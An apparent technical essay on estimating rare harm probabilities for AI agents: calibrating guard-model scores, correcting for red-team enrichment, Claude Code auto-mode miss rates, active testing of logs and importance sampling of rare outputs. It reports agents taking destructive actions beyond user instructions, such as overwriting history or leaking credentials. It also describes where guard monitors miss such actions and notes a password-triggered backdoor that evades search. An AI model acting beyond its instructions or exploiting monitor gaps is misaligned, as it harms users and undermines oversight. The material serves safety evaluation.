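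With 16 continuations, each target is a multiple of 6.25%. The guard model could still forecast smaller probabilities, because training averages over many similar situations. False positives are a more serious problem, as in any count of rare harm. The model that judged the continuations had a false positive rate of 5.8%. If that rate held throughout, even a perfectly safe situation would get an average target of 5.8%.

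All of these tests used data in which harm is common. About half of the emails in Bista and colleagues' test set were phishing or spam, and Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard only on harmful prompts. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small when half the cases are harmful, but it is 150 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000. On real traffic with that base rate, a guard model that always output zero would have an error of only 0.01 points. Good results on these benchmarks are a reason to try a guard model, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its small probabilities are right.

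### Converting scores into probabilities

To convert scores into probabilities, a developer needs labelled actions that the guard model did not see in training. Holding out the harmful actions matters most. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 training examples, 15% of them in the rare class. Training pushed more than half of the rare examples to the edge of the classifier's margin, so they looked far easier to recognise than new examples would be. A developer with only about 50 real harmful actions, roughly the number Anthropic had, could train the guard model on synthetic cases and save the real ones for converting its scores into probabilities.

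Let x be the log-odds of the guard model's score. The usual conversions are:

- **Temperature scaling:** new log-odds = x / T
- **Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling:** new log-odds = ax + b
- **Isotonic regression:** the best-fitting step function that never falls as x rises

Temperature scaling is a poor choice for rare harm, although it has only one number to fit, so 50 harmful actions are plenty. A score of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature, even if only 1 in 200 actions with that score is harmful. The temperatures that correct overconfidence are above 1, and they also raise small probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 100. A temperature fitted on one dataset also doesn't always work on others. Liu and colleagues tested this and found that, for judging replies, the fitted temperatures cut Llama-Guard's average error from 22.7 to 19.4 points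 but raised that of another guard model, MD-Judge, from 11.4 to 14.5.

Logistic scaling adds the shift b, which can lower every score at once. It can also be fitted with 50 harmful actions, provided there are plenty of harmless ones. If the n harmful actions have scores with mean m and standard deviation s, and the fitted probabilities are small, the standard error of the new log-odds is about

√[(1 + ((x − m) / s)²) / n]

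With n = 50 harms, the 95% margin of error is a factor of 1.3 at the average score of harmful actions, 1.9 at two standard deviations from that average, and 3.1 at four. Many harmless actions will have scores that far below the average, so their forecasts are the least certain. The formula also assumes the true relationship is a straight line, and 50 harms are enough to confirm this only over the range of scores where they occurred.

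Isotonic regression makes no such assumption, but it needs more data. Suppose a team labels 500,000 actions and finds 50 harms, and 300,000 of the actions score lower than any of the harmful ones. Isotonic regression gives all 300,000 a probability of exactly zero, because that score range contains no harms. Yet if future actions resemble these, the next harm has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring below all 50. The next million actions would include about 100 harms, and about two of those would have had a forecast of zero. The multiplicative error of those two forecasts is infinite, because the true probability of harm was above zero.

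The simplest repair is a floor. The team can add one imaginary harm to the empty range, which gives each action there a probability of 1 in 300,000. This agrees with the 1 in 51 argument, which also implies about one harm per 300,000 such actions. A more flexible repair is to use the logistic curve as a prior. If a range contains h harms among n actions, and the logistic curve gives it an average probability p₀, the estimate becomes

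(h + w × p₀) / (n + w)

where w is the number of actions that the prior is worth. With no harms among 300,000 actions, p₀ = 1 in 100,000 and w = 100,000, the estimate is 1 in 400,000. For a team with 50 harms, I would be wary of going beyond this: logistic scaling should do most of the work, and the step function is mainly a check on its shape.

Bista and colleagues use a similar-looking formula that also never returns zero. They count how many of n known harmless examples score at least as high as the new case, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless case. This helps control false alarms, but it is not a probability of harm.

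Converting scores into probabilities can't restore detail that the scores lack. Claude's stated scores took only 11 values, and when Bista and colleagues used them to aim for a false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 4.0%. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed that rate, because both methods give emails with the same score the same probability.

### Stated probabilities below 1%

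Sometimes no usable score exists and a developer has to ask a person or a language model for a small probability directly. There is little evidence that either can give a reliable one. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes, people who were 100% sure of an answer were right only 70% to 85% of the time. Alexander (2017), in *Probability and Predictions*, summarises how such errors grow in true/false quizzes:

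| Stated chance of being wrong | Actual share wrong | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 20% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

Between the first two rows, the stated chance of error falls by a factor of 1,000 but the actual error rate falls by only a quarter, so the extra zeros carried almost no information. These were quiz questions, and experts judging familiar commands may do better. But if reviewers are similarly overconfident when they call an action "almost certainly harmless", the forecast will be far too low.

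The wording of the question matters too. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the team was surprised by how large an effect asking the public for odds instead of percentages had. The employee expected experienced forecasters to be less affected, but described forecasting low probabilities as "very little studied".

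Tests of language models as forecasters rarely reach this range. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used 1,367 real events and put all forecasts from 0 to 10% in one group. OpenAI's o3 was almost always right in that group, but that result cannot show whether it could tell a 1 in 20 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even if each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected number to happen would be 0.14.

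A small probability is easier to defend if it is a product of larger ones. Suppose an agent asked to delete branches misreads which ones the user means in 1 of 50 requests, and in 1 of 200 of those cases no other copy of the work exists. The risk of permanent loss is then 1 in 10,000 per request, and the team can check each of the two larger probabilities with far fewer cases than it would need to check their product directly. The team has to estimate the second probability from cases where the agent misread the request. If misreadings are more common in badly kept repositories, where backups are also rarer, using the average rate of missing backups would make the product too low.

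## Correcting probabilities after adding red-team cases

Developers add many harmful cases to test sets, so a score that matches the frequencies in the test set can be thousands of times too high in real use. A single multiplication corrects the score, but only if the added cases resemble the harm that actually occurs.

### Why developers enrich test sets

Random sampling finds rare harms too slowly. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how many random cases it takes to measure a classifier's sensitivity. For a sensitivity s, a base rate π and a standard error w, the number is

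N = s(1 − s) / (w²π)

To measure a sensitivity of 83% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a team needs about 56 harmful actions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have to label about 560,000 random actions to find them.

Harmful cases are also more informative than harmless ones when a team fits a model. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which were at war. Researchers could keep all the wars, drop nearly 300,000 peaceful observations and reach much the same conclusions. If collecting negatives takes time or money, King and Zeng see little reason to gather more than about two to five for each positive. Between a sixth and a third of the cases in a test set built this way would be harmful.

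The extra harmful cases can come from real traffic, as in the earlier audit of flagged and unflagged actions. The team then knows each action's chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting gives the real rate of harm on average, whatever kinds of harm occur.

Red-teamers can also write harmful cases or provoke an agent into producing them. Nobody knows how often such cases would occur in real use, and some may practically never occur. The team therefore has no selection probabilities for weighting these cases. It needs a base rate from another source and an assumption about how the red-team cases relate to real ones.

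### Prior correction

Bayes' rule shows what enrichment changes. Let x stand for everything the guard model can see about an action. If its score is calibrated on the enriched set, then

model odds = enriched-set odds × P(x | H) / P(x | not H)

where the enriched-set odds are the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones. In real use, the odds of harm for the same action are

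corrected odds = real base-rate odds × P(x | H) / P(x | not H)

If harmful actions look the same in the test set as in real use, and harmless actions do too, the likelihood ratio is the same in both lines. Dividing one line by the other cancels it and gives the prior correction:

corrected odds = model odds × (real base-rate odds / enriched-set odds)

Suppose half of the test set is harmful and the real rate is 1 in 10,000. The enriched-set odds are 1 and the real odds are 1 to 9,999, so the correction divides all odds by 9,999:

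| Score on the enriched set | Model odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.5 |

The correction subtracts 9.21 from the natural log-odds of every score. The ranking stays the same, but tiny differences between high scores become important. The largest bfloat16 value below 1 is about 0.996, which corrects to 2.5%, so guard model scores stored in bfloat16 cannot give a corrected probability between 2.5% and 100%.

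Small calibration errors on the enriched set grow in the same way. If a guard model gives a score of 0.999 to a group of cases and 99% of them are harmful, it is off by less than a percentage point. After correction, its forecast is 9%, but the true figure is 1%.

For logistic regression, King and Zeng write the correction as a change to the constant term β₀, which leaves all the other coefficients alone:

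corrected β₀ = fitted β₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the real share of positives and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ = 0.0001 and ȳ = 0.5, this again subtracts 9.21. The alternative is to refit the model with a weight of τ / ȳ on each positive and (1 − τ) / (1 − ȳ) on each negative, which are 0.0002 and 1.9998 in this example. Weighting is slightly less precise but works better when the model has the wrong form. King and Zeng usually prefer it if τ is known, although the standard errors that software normally reports for it are badly biased.

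They also warn that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. In a simplified case they work out, the estimated log-odds are too low by about 1 / (2h) when the sample has h harmful actions and many more harmless ones. With 50 harmful actions, the forecasts are only about 1% too low, which is negligible next to the other errors discussed here.

Sometimes a team adds no harmful cases and just discards most of the harmless ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, credits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015) with the correction for this. If the team keeps every harmful action and a random share β of the harmless ones, the odds in the remaining data are 1/β times too high, so

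corrected odds = β × model odds

or, for a score p, corrected probability = βp / (βp + 1 − p). If the team keeps 1 in 100 harmless actions, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.0099. The team chose β itself, so it doesn't need to know the base rate.

Both versions require scores that are calibrated on the enriched set, which some models don't produce. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the correction for discarded negatives is unsuitable for random forests, which average many decision trees. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, advise against applying logistic scaling uncritically after discarding negatives. They say it may be suitable if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

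Tasche (2025) points out that a set of probabilities can be adjusted to a new average in more than one way. Suppose a guard model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, both calibrated on a half-harmful set. If the assumption behind prior correction holds, about a tenth of real actions get the higher score. To reach an average of 1 in 10,000 over all traffic, prior correction turns the two scores into 9 in 10,000 and 1 in 90,000. Multiplying both scores by the same constant could instead give 5 in 10,000 and 1 in 18,000. Both pairs have the same average, so both would pass a check of overall calibration. But high-scoring actions are 81 times as risky as the rest under prior correction, and only 9 times as risky when the scores are multiplied by a constant.

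### When the added cases differ from real harm

King and Zeng illustrate the danger with a researcher who compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ from the public in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, which distorts the comparison. One remedy is to draw the comparison group from people who took the same test and did not have cancer, though the results then apply only to people with similar symptoms and habits.

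A team that combines red-team harms with harmless actions from real traffic can make the same mistake. If the red-team cases come from small test repositories with made-up file names, a guard model trained on the mixture can tell the two groups apart without recognising harm. Its scores on the enriched set will look excellent, but this shortcut won't work on real traffic, where harmful and harmless actions come from the same repositories. Asking the red-teamers to produce harmless cases in the same environments removes the shortcut, though it doesn't make the harmful cases more realistic.

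Liu tested prior correction on models trained with SMOTE, a common technique that creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones. On five public datasets, gradient-boosting models had an average calibration error of 9.0 percentage points. The error was 9.6 points after prior correction and 2.6 after isotonic regression on held-out data. Liu suggests that interpolation changes what positives look like as well as how common they are, so a formula based only on the base rate can't undo both changes.

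The averages exaggerate the failure, because these models already had an error of about 8 points without any artificial cases, and prior correction could not have removed that. The evidence is clearer in one dataset, where the correction raised the error from 3.5 to 8.2 points. None of the datasets had more than about 70 negatives per positive, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem would be at 1 in 10,000. But SMOTE starts from real positives, and cases that a red-teamer invents may differ from real harm much more than SMOTE's cases do.

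### What Claude Code's evaluation shows

In Claude Code's auto mode, a guard model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's evaluation of this mode shows how much the choice of harmful cases can matter. The 10,000 ordinary tool calls came from Anthropic employees' work. The 52 real harmful cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The 1,000 synthetic leaks included attempts to post sensitive files to a website or embed credentials in a web address.

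The guard model first applies a quick yes/no filter, which flags 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of the real harmful actions and 1.8% of the synthetic leaks. It then re-evaluates each flagged call with written reasoning. This cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17% for the real harmful actions and 5.7% for the synthetic leaks.

Anthropic later reported miss rates on two more sets. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the guard model missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands planted in the sessions. The AI safety startup Apollo Research injected synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the guard model missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

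The table assumes that 1 in 10,000 of the actions the guard model checks is harmful, and uses a false-positive rate of 0.4% throughout:

| Harmful cases used | Missed | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | Chance that an allowed action is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% | 1 in 49 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% | 1 in 46 | 1 in 90,000 |
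| Apollo Research's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 142,000 |
| Synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 1 in 43 | 1 in 175,000 |

The probability that an allowed action is harmful varies threefold between the top and bottom rows, while the probability that a flagged action is harmful varies by only about 13%. The likelihood ratio is s / f for a flagged action and (1 − s) / (1 − f) for an allowed one. From the top row to the bottom, the sensitivity s rises by about a seventh, but the miss rate 1 − s falls by two thirds. Imperfect red-team cases are therefore good enough for interpreting a flag, but much less reliable for estimating how many harmful actions get through. That estimate is 17 per million actions in the top row and about 6 in the bottom row.

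The rows are not strictly comparable because Anthropic changed the guard model between tests and did not publish a new false-positive rate. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since those attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Real cases are probably harder because they depend on what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier code submission but has not authorised the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Consent is rarely in doubt in an attempt to smuggle out credentials.

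The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9% to 30%. That range corresponds to a risk of between 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 33,000 for an allowed action. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to those leaks. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, which would almost entirely reflect the synthetic leaks because there are so many more of them.

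The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are a random sample of real harms. They are not, because someone had to notice each one, and harms that people overlook may also be harder for a guard model to spot. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage. Both problems would make the true miss rate higher than 17%.

The base rate also has to refer to the same actions as the error rates, since many calls never reach the guard model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of all calls is harmful, and Claude Code's fixed rules approve 90% of calls, none of them harmful. Then 1 in 1,000 of the calls that reach the guard model is harmful. If the 0.4% false-positive rate applies to those calls, a flagged call has a 17% chance of being harmful instead of 2%.

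### Why harm shares among flagged sessions are not base rates

Anthropic's shares of sessions with serious unrequested harm, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, cover only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Using 6.3% as the base rate in the calculation above would give a 93% chance of harm after a flag.

The share of all sessions that contain such harm is

P(harm) = P(flagged) × P(harm | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(harm | not flagged)

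and Anthropic published only P(harm | flagged). If the pipeline flagged 1 in 100 manually approved sessions, the flagged harms alone would amount to 1 in 1,600 sessions. If it flagged 1 in 10,000, they would amount to 1 in 160,000. Harms in unflagged sessions would add an unknown amount to either figure, and turning the result into a rate per action would also require the number of actions in each session.

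The comparison between the two modes also depends on the flagging rates. If the pipeline flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 flagged harms per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the order. There is no evidence that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the published shares.

### Weights, real cases and a range of base rates

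A team can make better use of red-team cases by grouping them by type of harm and weighting each group separately. Suppose the team estimates from incident logs that 80% of real harms are actions beyond the user's instructions and 20% are data leaks. The estimated miss rate is then 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 5.7% = 14.7%. When the team fits a probability model to the same data, each of the 52 real cases should count about 77 times as much as each synthetic leak. The synthetic cases still have to resemble real leaks, but they no longer represent every other kind of harm. They also add little precision, since the standard error of the combined miss rate is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the 52 real cases alone.

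A team can estimate probabilities with even a few real harmful actions if it follows the split suggested earlier, training on synthetic cases and keeping the real ones for converting scores to probabilities. In a set of Anthropic's 52 real harmful actions and 10,000 ordinary ones, the harmful share is about 0.5%, so moving to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means dividing the odds of harm by 52. The red-team cases then affect how actions are ranked but not the size of the probabilities. Liu's results support this approach, because recalibrating on held-out data worked where the formula failed. Any bias in how people found the 52 cases will still affect the probabilities.

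The base rate itself is often little more than a guess. King and Zeng have adapted their method to a real share that is unknown or known only within limits, and Zelig, a statistics package that implements the original method, accepts a lower and an upper bound. For auto mode, with the miss rate of 17%, a range of base rates gives:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | Chance that an allowed action is harmful |
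|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 1 in 590,000 |

These probabilities vary by a factor of about 100, but the decision whether to check an action may not change. In the earlier example, where a harm costs $50,000 and a human check costs $5, a check pays for itself if the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. Flagged actions are therefore worth checking at every base rate in the table. Allowed actions are worth checking only if the base rate is above about 1 in 1,700, so the team only needs to determine whether the base rate is above that level. The base rate can change after release, so the team may have to reassess this later.

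### Choosing which real actions to label

A team with many logged actions can avoid most of these assumptions by searching the logs for real harms. In the audit described earlier, the team fixed each action's chance of selection in advance. In active testing, the team updates those chances as labels come in, using the harms it has already found to decide where to look next.

Labelling the most suspicious actions and reporting the share that proves harmful would greatly overstate the base rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, remove this bias by picking each action at random with a known probability and weighting the result. If the team labels M of N actions without repeats, and picks the m-th with probability q from those that remain, its weight is

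v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

With uniform sampling, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the team picks an action with ten times the uniform probability and labels only a small part of the log, the action's weight is about 0.1. If harmful actions are labeled 1 and harmless ones 0, the average of weight times label is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of the log.

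A perfect rule would pick only harmful actions, but to use it the team would already have to know the labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical version. For counting harms, it makes q proportional to the square root of the estimated probability of harm, so an action with an estimated risk of 1 in 100 is ten times as likely to be picked as one with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

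Marchant and Rubinstein tested a similar method on seven datasets, one of which had 3,381 negatives per positive. They used it to estimate the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On a record-matching task with about 50 positives among 53,753 cases, the mean squared error from random sampling was at least ten times that of methods that favoured likely positives, so random sampling would need roughly ten times as many labels for an equally reliable estimate. When the classifier's scores were already accurate, updating the selection chances was little better than choosing them well at the start.

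Active testing can miss harmful actions that the model guiding the search scores as harmless. If that model is also the guard model under test, the search will almost never select the actions that it confidently misjudges. Kossen and colleagues therefore generally recommend guiding the search with a separate model, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that this separate model can be smaller than the one under test and doesn't need updating as labels arrive.

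Reserving some labels for uniform sampling gives every action a chance of selection but produces very large weights, as in the earlier audit. If a team uses a tenth of its 5,000 labels this way on a million actions, each action has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. A harmful action that could be selected only through uniform sampling would add about 2,000 to the estimated total.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also use labels for the whole log from a model that is inexpensive to run. They subtract λ times the difference between each of these labels and their average, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ and can make it more precise. They suggest setting λ to 1 or ½ if these labels are informative, and report good results on regression and image classification.

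Those values could increase the variance when harm is rare. The earlier grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and under uniform sampling, λ = 1 would make the variance about ten times larger and λ = ½ nearly three times larger, because the grader's false flags far outnumber the real harms. The best value, about 0.08, reduces the variance by only 7%. This grader's flags are more useful for choosing which actions people label.

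## Importance sampling of rare harmful behaviour

A search of the logs finds only harms that have already happened. Before release, a developer can run an agent many times in a test situation and estimate the elicitation probability from how often it does harm. But if that probability is 1 in 10,000, a thousand runs will usually contain no harm. In importance sampling, the developer instead runs an altered version of the model that misbehaves far more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

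### Weighting samples from an altered model

Fix one situation, and let y stand for everything the model might write in it, including any commands. The real model produces y with probability p(y) and the altered model with probability q(y). Let h(y) be 1 if y meets the definition of harm and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability μ is the total probability of the harmful outputs:

μ = sum over y of p(y) × h(y)

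Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the altered model's outputs:

μ = sum over y of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The developer can therefore draw N outputs from the altered model and calculate

estimate of μ = (1 / N) × sum over samples of w(y) × h(y), with w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The ratio w is called the importance weight. Suppose the real model writes a certain destructive command once in 10,000 runs and the altered model writes it once in 5. The altered model writes it 2,000 times as often, so w is 1/2,000 and each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a harm. The inverse-probability weighting in the audit of unflagged actions uses the same idea.

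Suppose 1,000 runs of the altered model contain 200 harmful outputs with a mean weight of 0.0005. These weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the weights are all equal, the standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million runs to reach the same relative error.

Unequal weights reduce the saving. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part that depends on how often the altered model does harm and a part that depends on how much the weights vary. Their result can be written as

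(standard error / μ)² = (1 − r + c²) / (r × N)

where r is the harmful share of the altered model's outputs, and c is the standard deviation of the harmful outputs' weights divided by their mean. In the example r is 0.2. If c is 3 instead of 0, the standard error rises from 6% to 22%, which ordinary sampling could match with about 200,000 runs.

A perfect altered model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the real model produces them. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single sample would give μ exactly. Building that model requires already knowing μ, so developers look for one that causes harm often and in roughly the ways the real model would.

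### Effective sample size and missed routes to harm

Suppose the developer makes one more run and gets a harmful output with a weight of 0.5. The weights now add up to 0.6, so the estimate rises sixfold, to 6 in 10,000.

The effective sample size shows how much an estimate depends on a few large weights. For the harmful samples it is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

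With 200 equal weights, the effective sample size is 200. After the extra run it falls to 1.4, so the 201 harmful samples give little more information than a single sample would.

Such a fall is a useful warning, but it occurs only if the heavy sample is drawn. Suppose the agent that was asked to clean up old branches can destroy shared work in two ways. The first is an explicit delete command, which the real model issues in 1 of 10,000 runs and the altered model in 1 of 5. The second is a synchronisation command that deletes branches as a side effect, which the real model runs in 5 of 10,000 runs and the altered model in 10 of 10,000. The true probability of harm is 6 in 10,000, and the second route has a weight of 0.5.

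In 37% of batches of 1,000 runs, the altered model never takes the second route. The developer then gets an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, which is one sixth of the true probability. The estimate still looks precise, because its effective sample size is about 200 and its standard error is 6%.

The problem is worse if the altered model hardly ever takes the second route. If it does so in 1 of 100,000 runs, 99% of batches miss the route, and most of the others give an estimate of about 5%, which is far too high. As long as the altered model has some chance of producing every harmful output the real model can produce, importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average over all possible batches is correct. But a developer has only one batch, and the estimate from that batch can still be far off.

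Yang and colleagues warn that the observed effective sample size can stay high no matter how much variance the unseen routes contribute. In their experiments, an altered model that drifted too far towards easily found examples gave severe underestimates. They also took a model altered to produce one word and used it to estimate the chance that it or certain other words would appear. The error grew as they added more words to this set that the alteration had not targeted.

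Other samplers can fail in the same way. The same study tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores outputs through a chain of small changes. The method found no examples of any of three events with probabilities between about 1 in 560,000 and 1 in 70 million, so it estimated each probability as zero. Yang and colleagues note that such chains can miss an event and still pass the standard convergence test.

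A partial remedy is to use the real model for some of the runs. If the developer picks the real model at random for a tenth of the runs and calculates q for the mixture, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much an unexpected harmful run can distort the estimate, but it does little to help find such runs. In the example, the 100 or so real runs would have only a 5% chance of including the second route. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing one for the whole run. This also caps the weights, but the cap grows so quickly with length that it is useless for long outputs.

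A second altered model, built differently, is more likely to expose a missed route. If two estimates for the same situation disagree and no single weight dominates either, I would trust the higher one, because missing a route can only lower an estimate.

### Experiments that vary the inputs

Harm can be rare because few situations lead to it, or because the model rarely causes it in any one situation. Some experiments sample unusual inputs and others sample unusual outputs, so they measure different things.

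Early work on learned agents varied the inputs. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied simulated driving and humanoid control, where ordinary sampling can miss failures entirely. They used the failures of earlier, less robust versions of an agent to choose which starting conditions to test most often, then reweighted the results to reflect how often those conditions normally occur. The method has the weakness described above, because it becomes unreliable if the final agent fails in different situations from its predecessors.

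Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to small language models with one, two or four layers. They turned off random sampling, so each prompt always gave the same output, and estimated how often a random prompt would make a chosen token the model's top choice. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

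Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. A version that treated each prompt token separately did better on the smaller models, and one that searched over whole prompts did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton point out that researchers can use any red-teaming method for importance sampling if they can calculate the probability ratios. This would supply the selection probabilities that red-team cases usually lack.

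They also describe a case where the approach cannot work. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to state. An agent that misbehaves only after a secret password would pose a similar problem, since a search for inputs that trigger harm would find none.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a more recent method that works on commercial models when only their replies are visible. It builds random prompts from the vocabulary of a separate, openly available model and moves towards the rare event through a series of less extreme ones. This is a form of multilevel splitting and does not use importance weights. With 3,700 queries, RARETRAP estimated a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at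 a high reasoning setting, would write at least 20,000 tokens.

The events in this study are over-long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but are not harmful actions. The results also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. For repetitive replies from Qwen3.8-27B, prompts built from one outside model gave a probability of 5.0%, and those built from another gave 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

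### Experiments that vary the outputs

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often repeated sampling leads to a harmful reply. They build a family of altered models by shifting the target model's internal activity as it writes. They tune the alteration on a tenth of the requests, then use the same altered model for every request. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to innocent questions, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

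The evidence is weakest for the smallest probabilities. Each comparison value came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so a value of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful reply. The 95% confidence interval for the true probability then runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 is therefore included only if a harmful reply happens to appear in the sample, and its comparison value is then at least ten times too high. For one request to the model Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 in a trillion. Nobody can check that figure by ordinary sampling, and it could equally result from a safe model or from a route to harm that the method missed.

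Yang and colleagues made their estimates checkable by choosing events whose probabilities they could also calculate another way. They studied GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most of the 319 events, a chosen token appeared within 10 to 50 tokens of text. Others required several tokens or a high score from a profanity classifier.

They made the altered model by adjusting the original's weights, training it to produce the event often while staying as close to the original as possible. They then made each estimate from only 128 samples. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would have needed thousands of times more compute, even counting the compute used to train the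 altered model.

For an event with a probability of almost exactly 1 in 10,000, three words appearing in a given order, importance sampling needed 256 samples where ordinary sampling needed 28,999. But once training the altered model was included, importance sampling used more than twice as much compute overall. For an event about 80 times rarer, it used 35 times less compute than ordinary sampling. A developer who can use one altered model for many situations, as Angell and colleagues did, spreads the training compute across them and may save compute at higher probabilities too.

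A developer can also use a less safe variant without importance weights, by blending it with the real model in different proportions, measuring the harm rate in blends where harm is common, and extending the trend to the real model alone. On the open model Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, the test measured discrimination rather than calibration, meaning how well each method separated requests that the model fulfilled at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never fulfilled. The method can also miss a route to harm that the less safe variant does not use.

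*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the real model instead of an altered one. The method pauses many replies at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others, adjusting the replies' weights so that the total probability stays the same. If the developer later changes the definition of harm, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another. The method is related to multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to a model's internal activity.

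| Work | What varies | How it reaches rare events | Event measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Inputs: starting conditions | Failures of earlier agents | Failures in simulated driving and humanoid control |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs: prompts | Search for prompts that favour the event | One chosen token as the top choice |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly inputs: prompts | A series of less extreme events | Over-long or repetitive replies |
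| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Altered model | Harmful, flattering or made-up replies |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Altered model | Chosen tokens or profanity |
| Liu, Didier and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Copies of promising partial replies | Safety-related events such as toxic stories |

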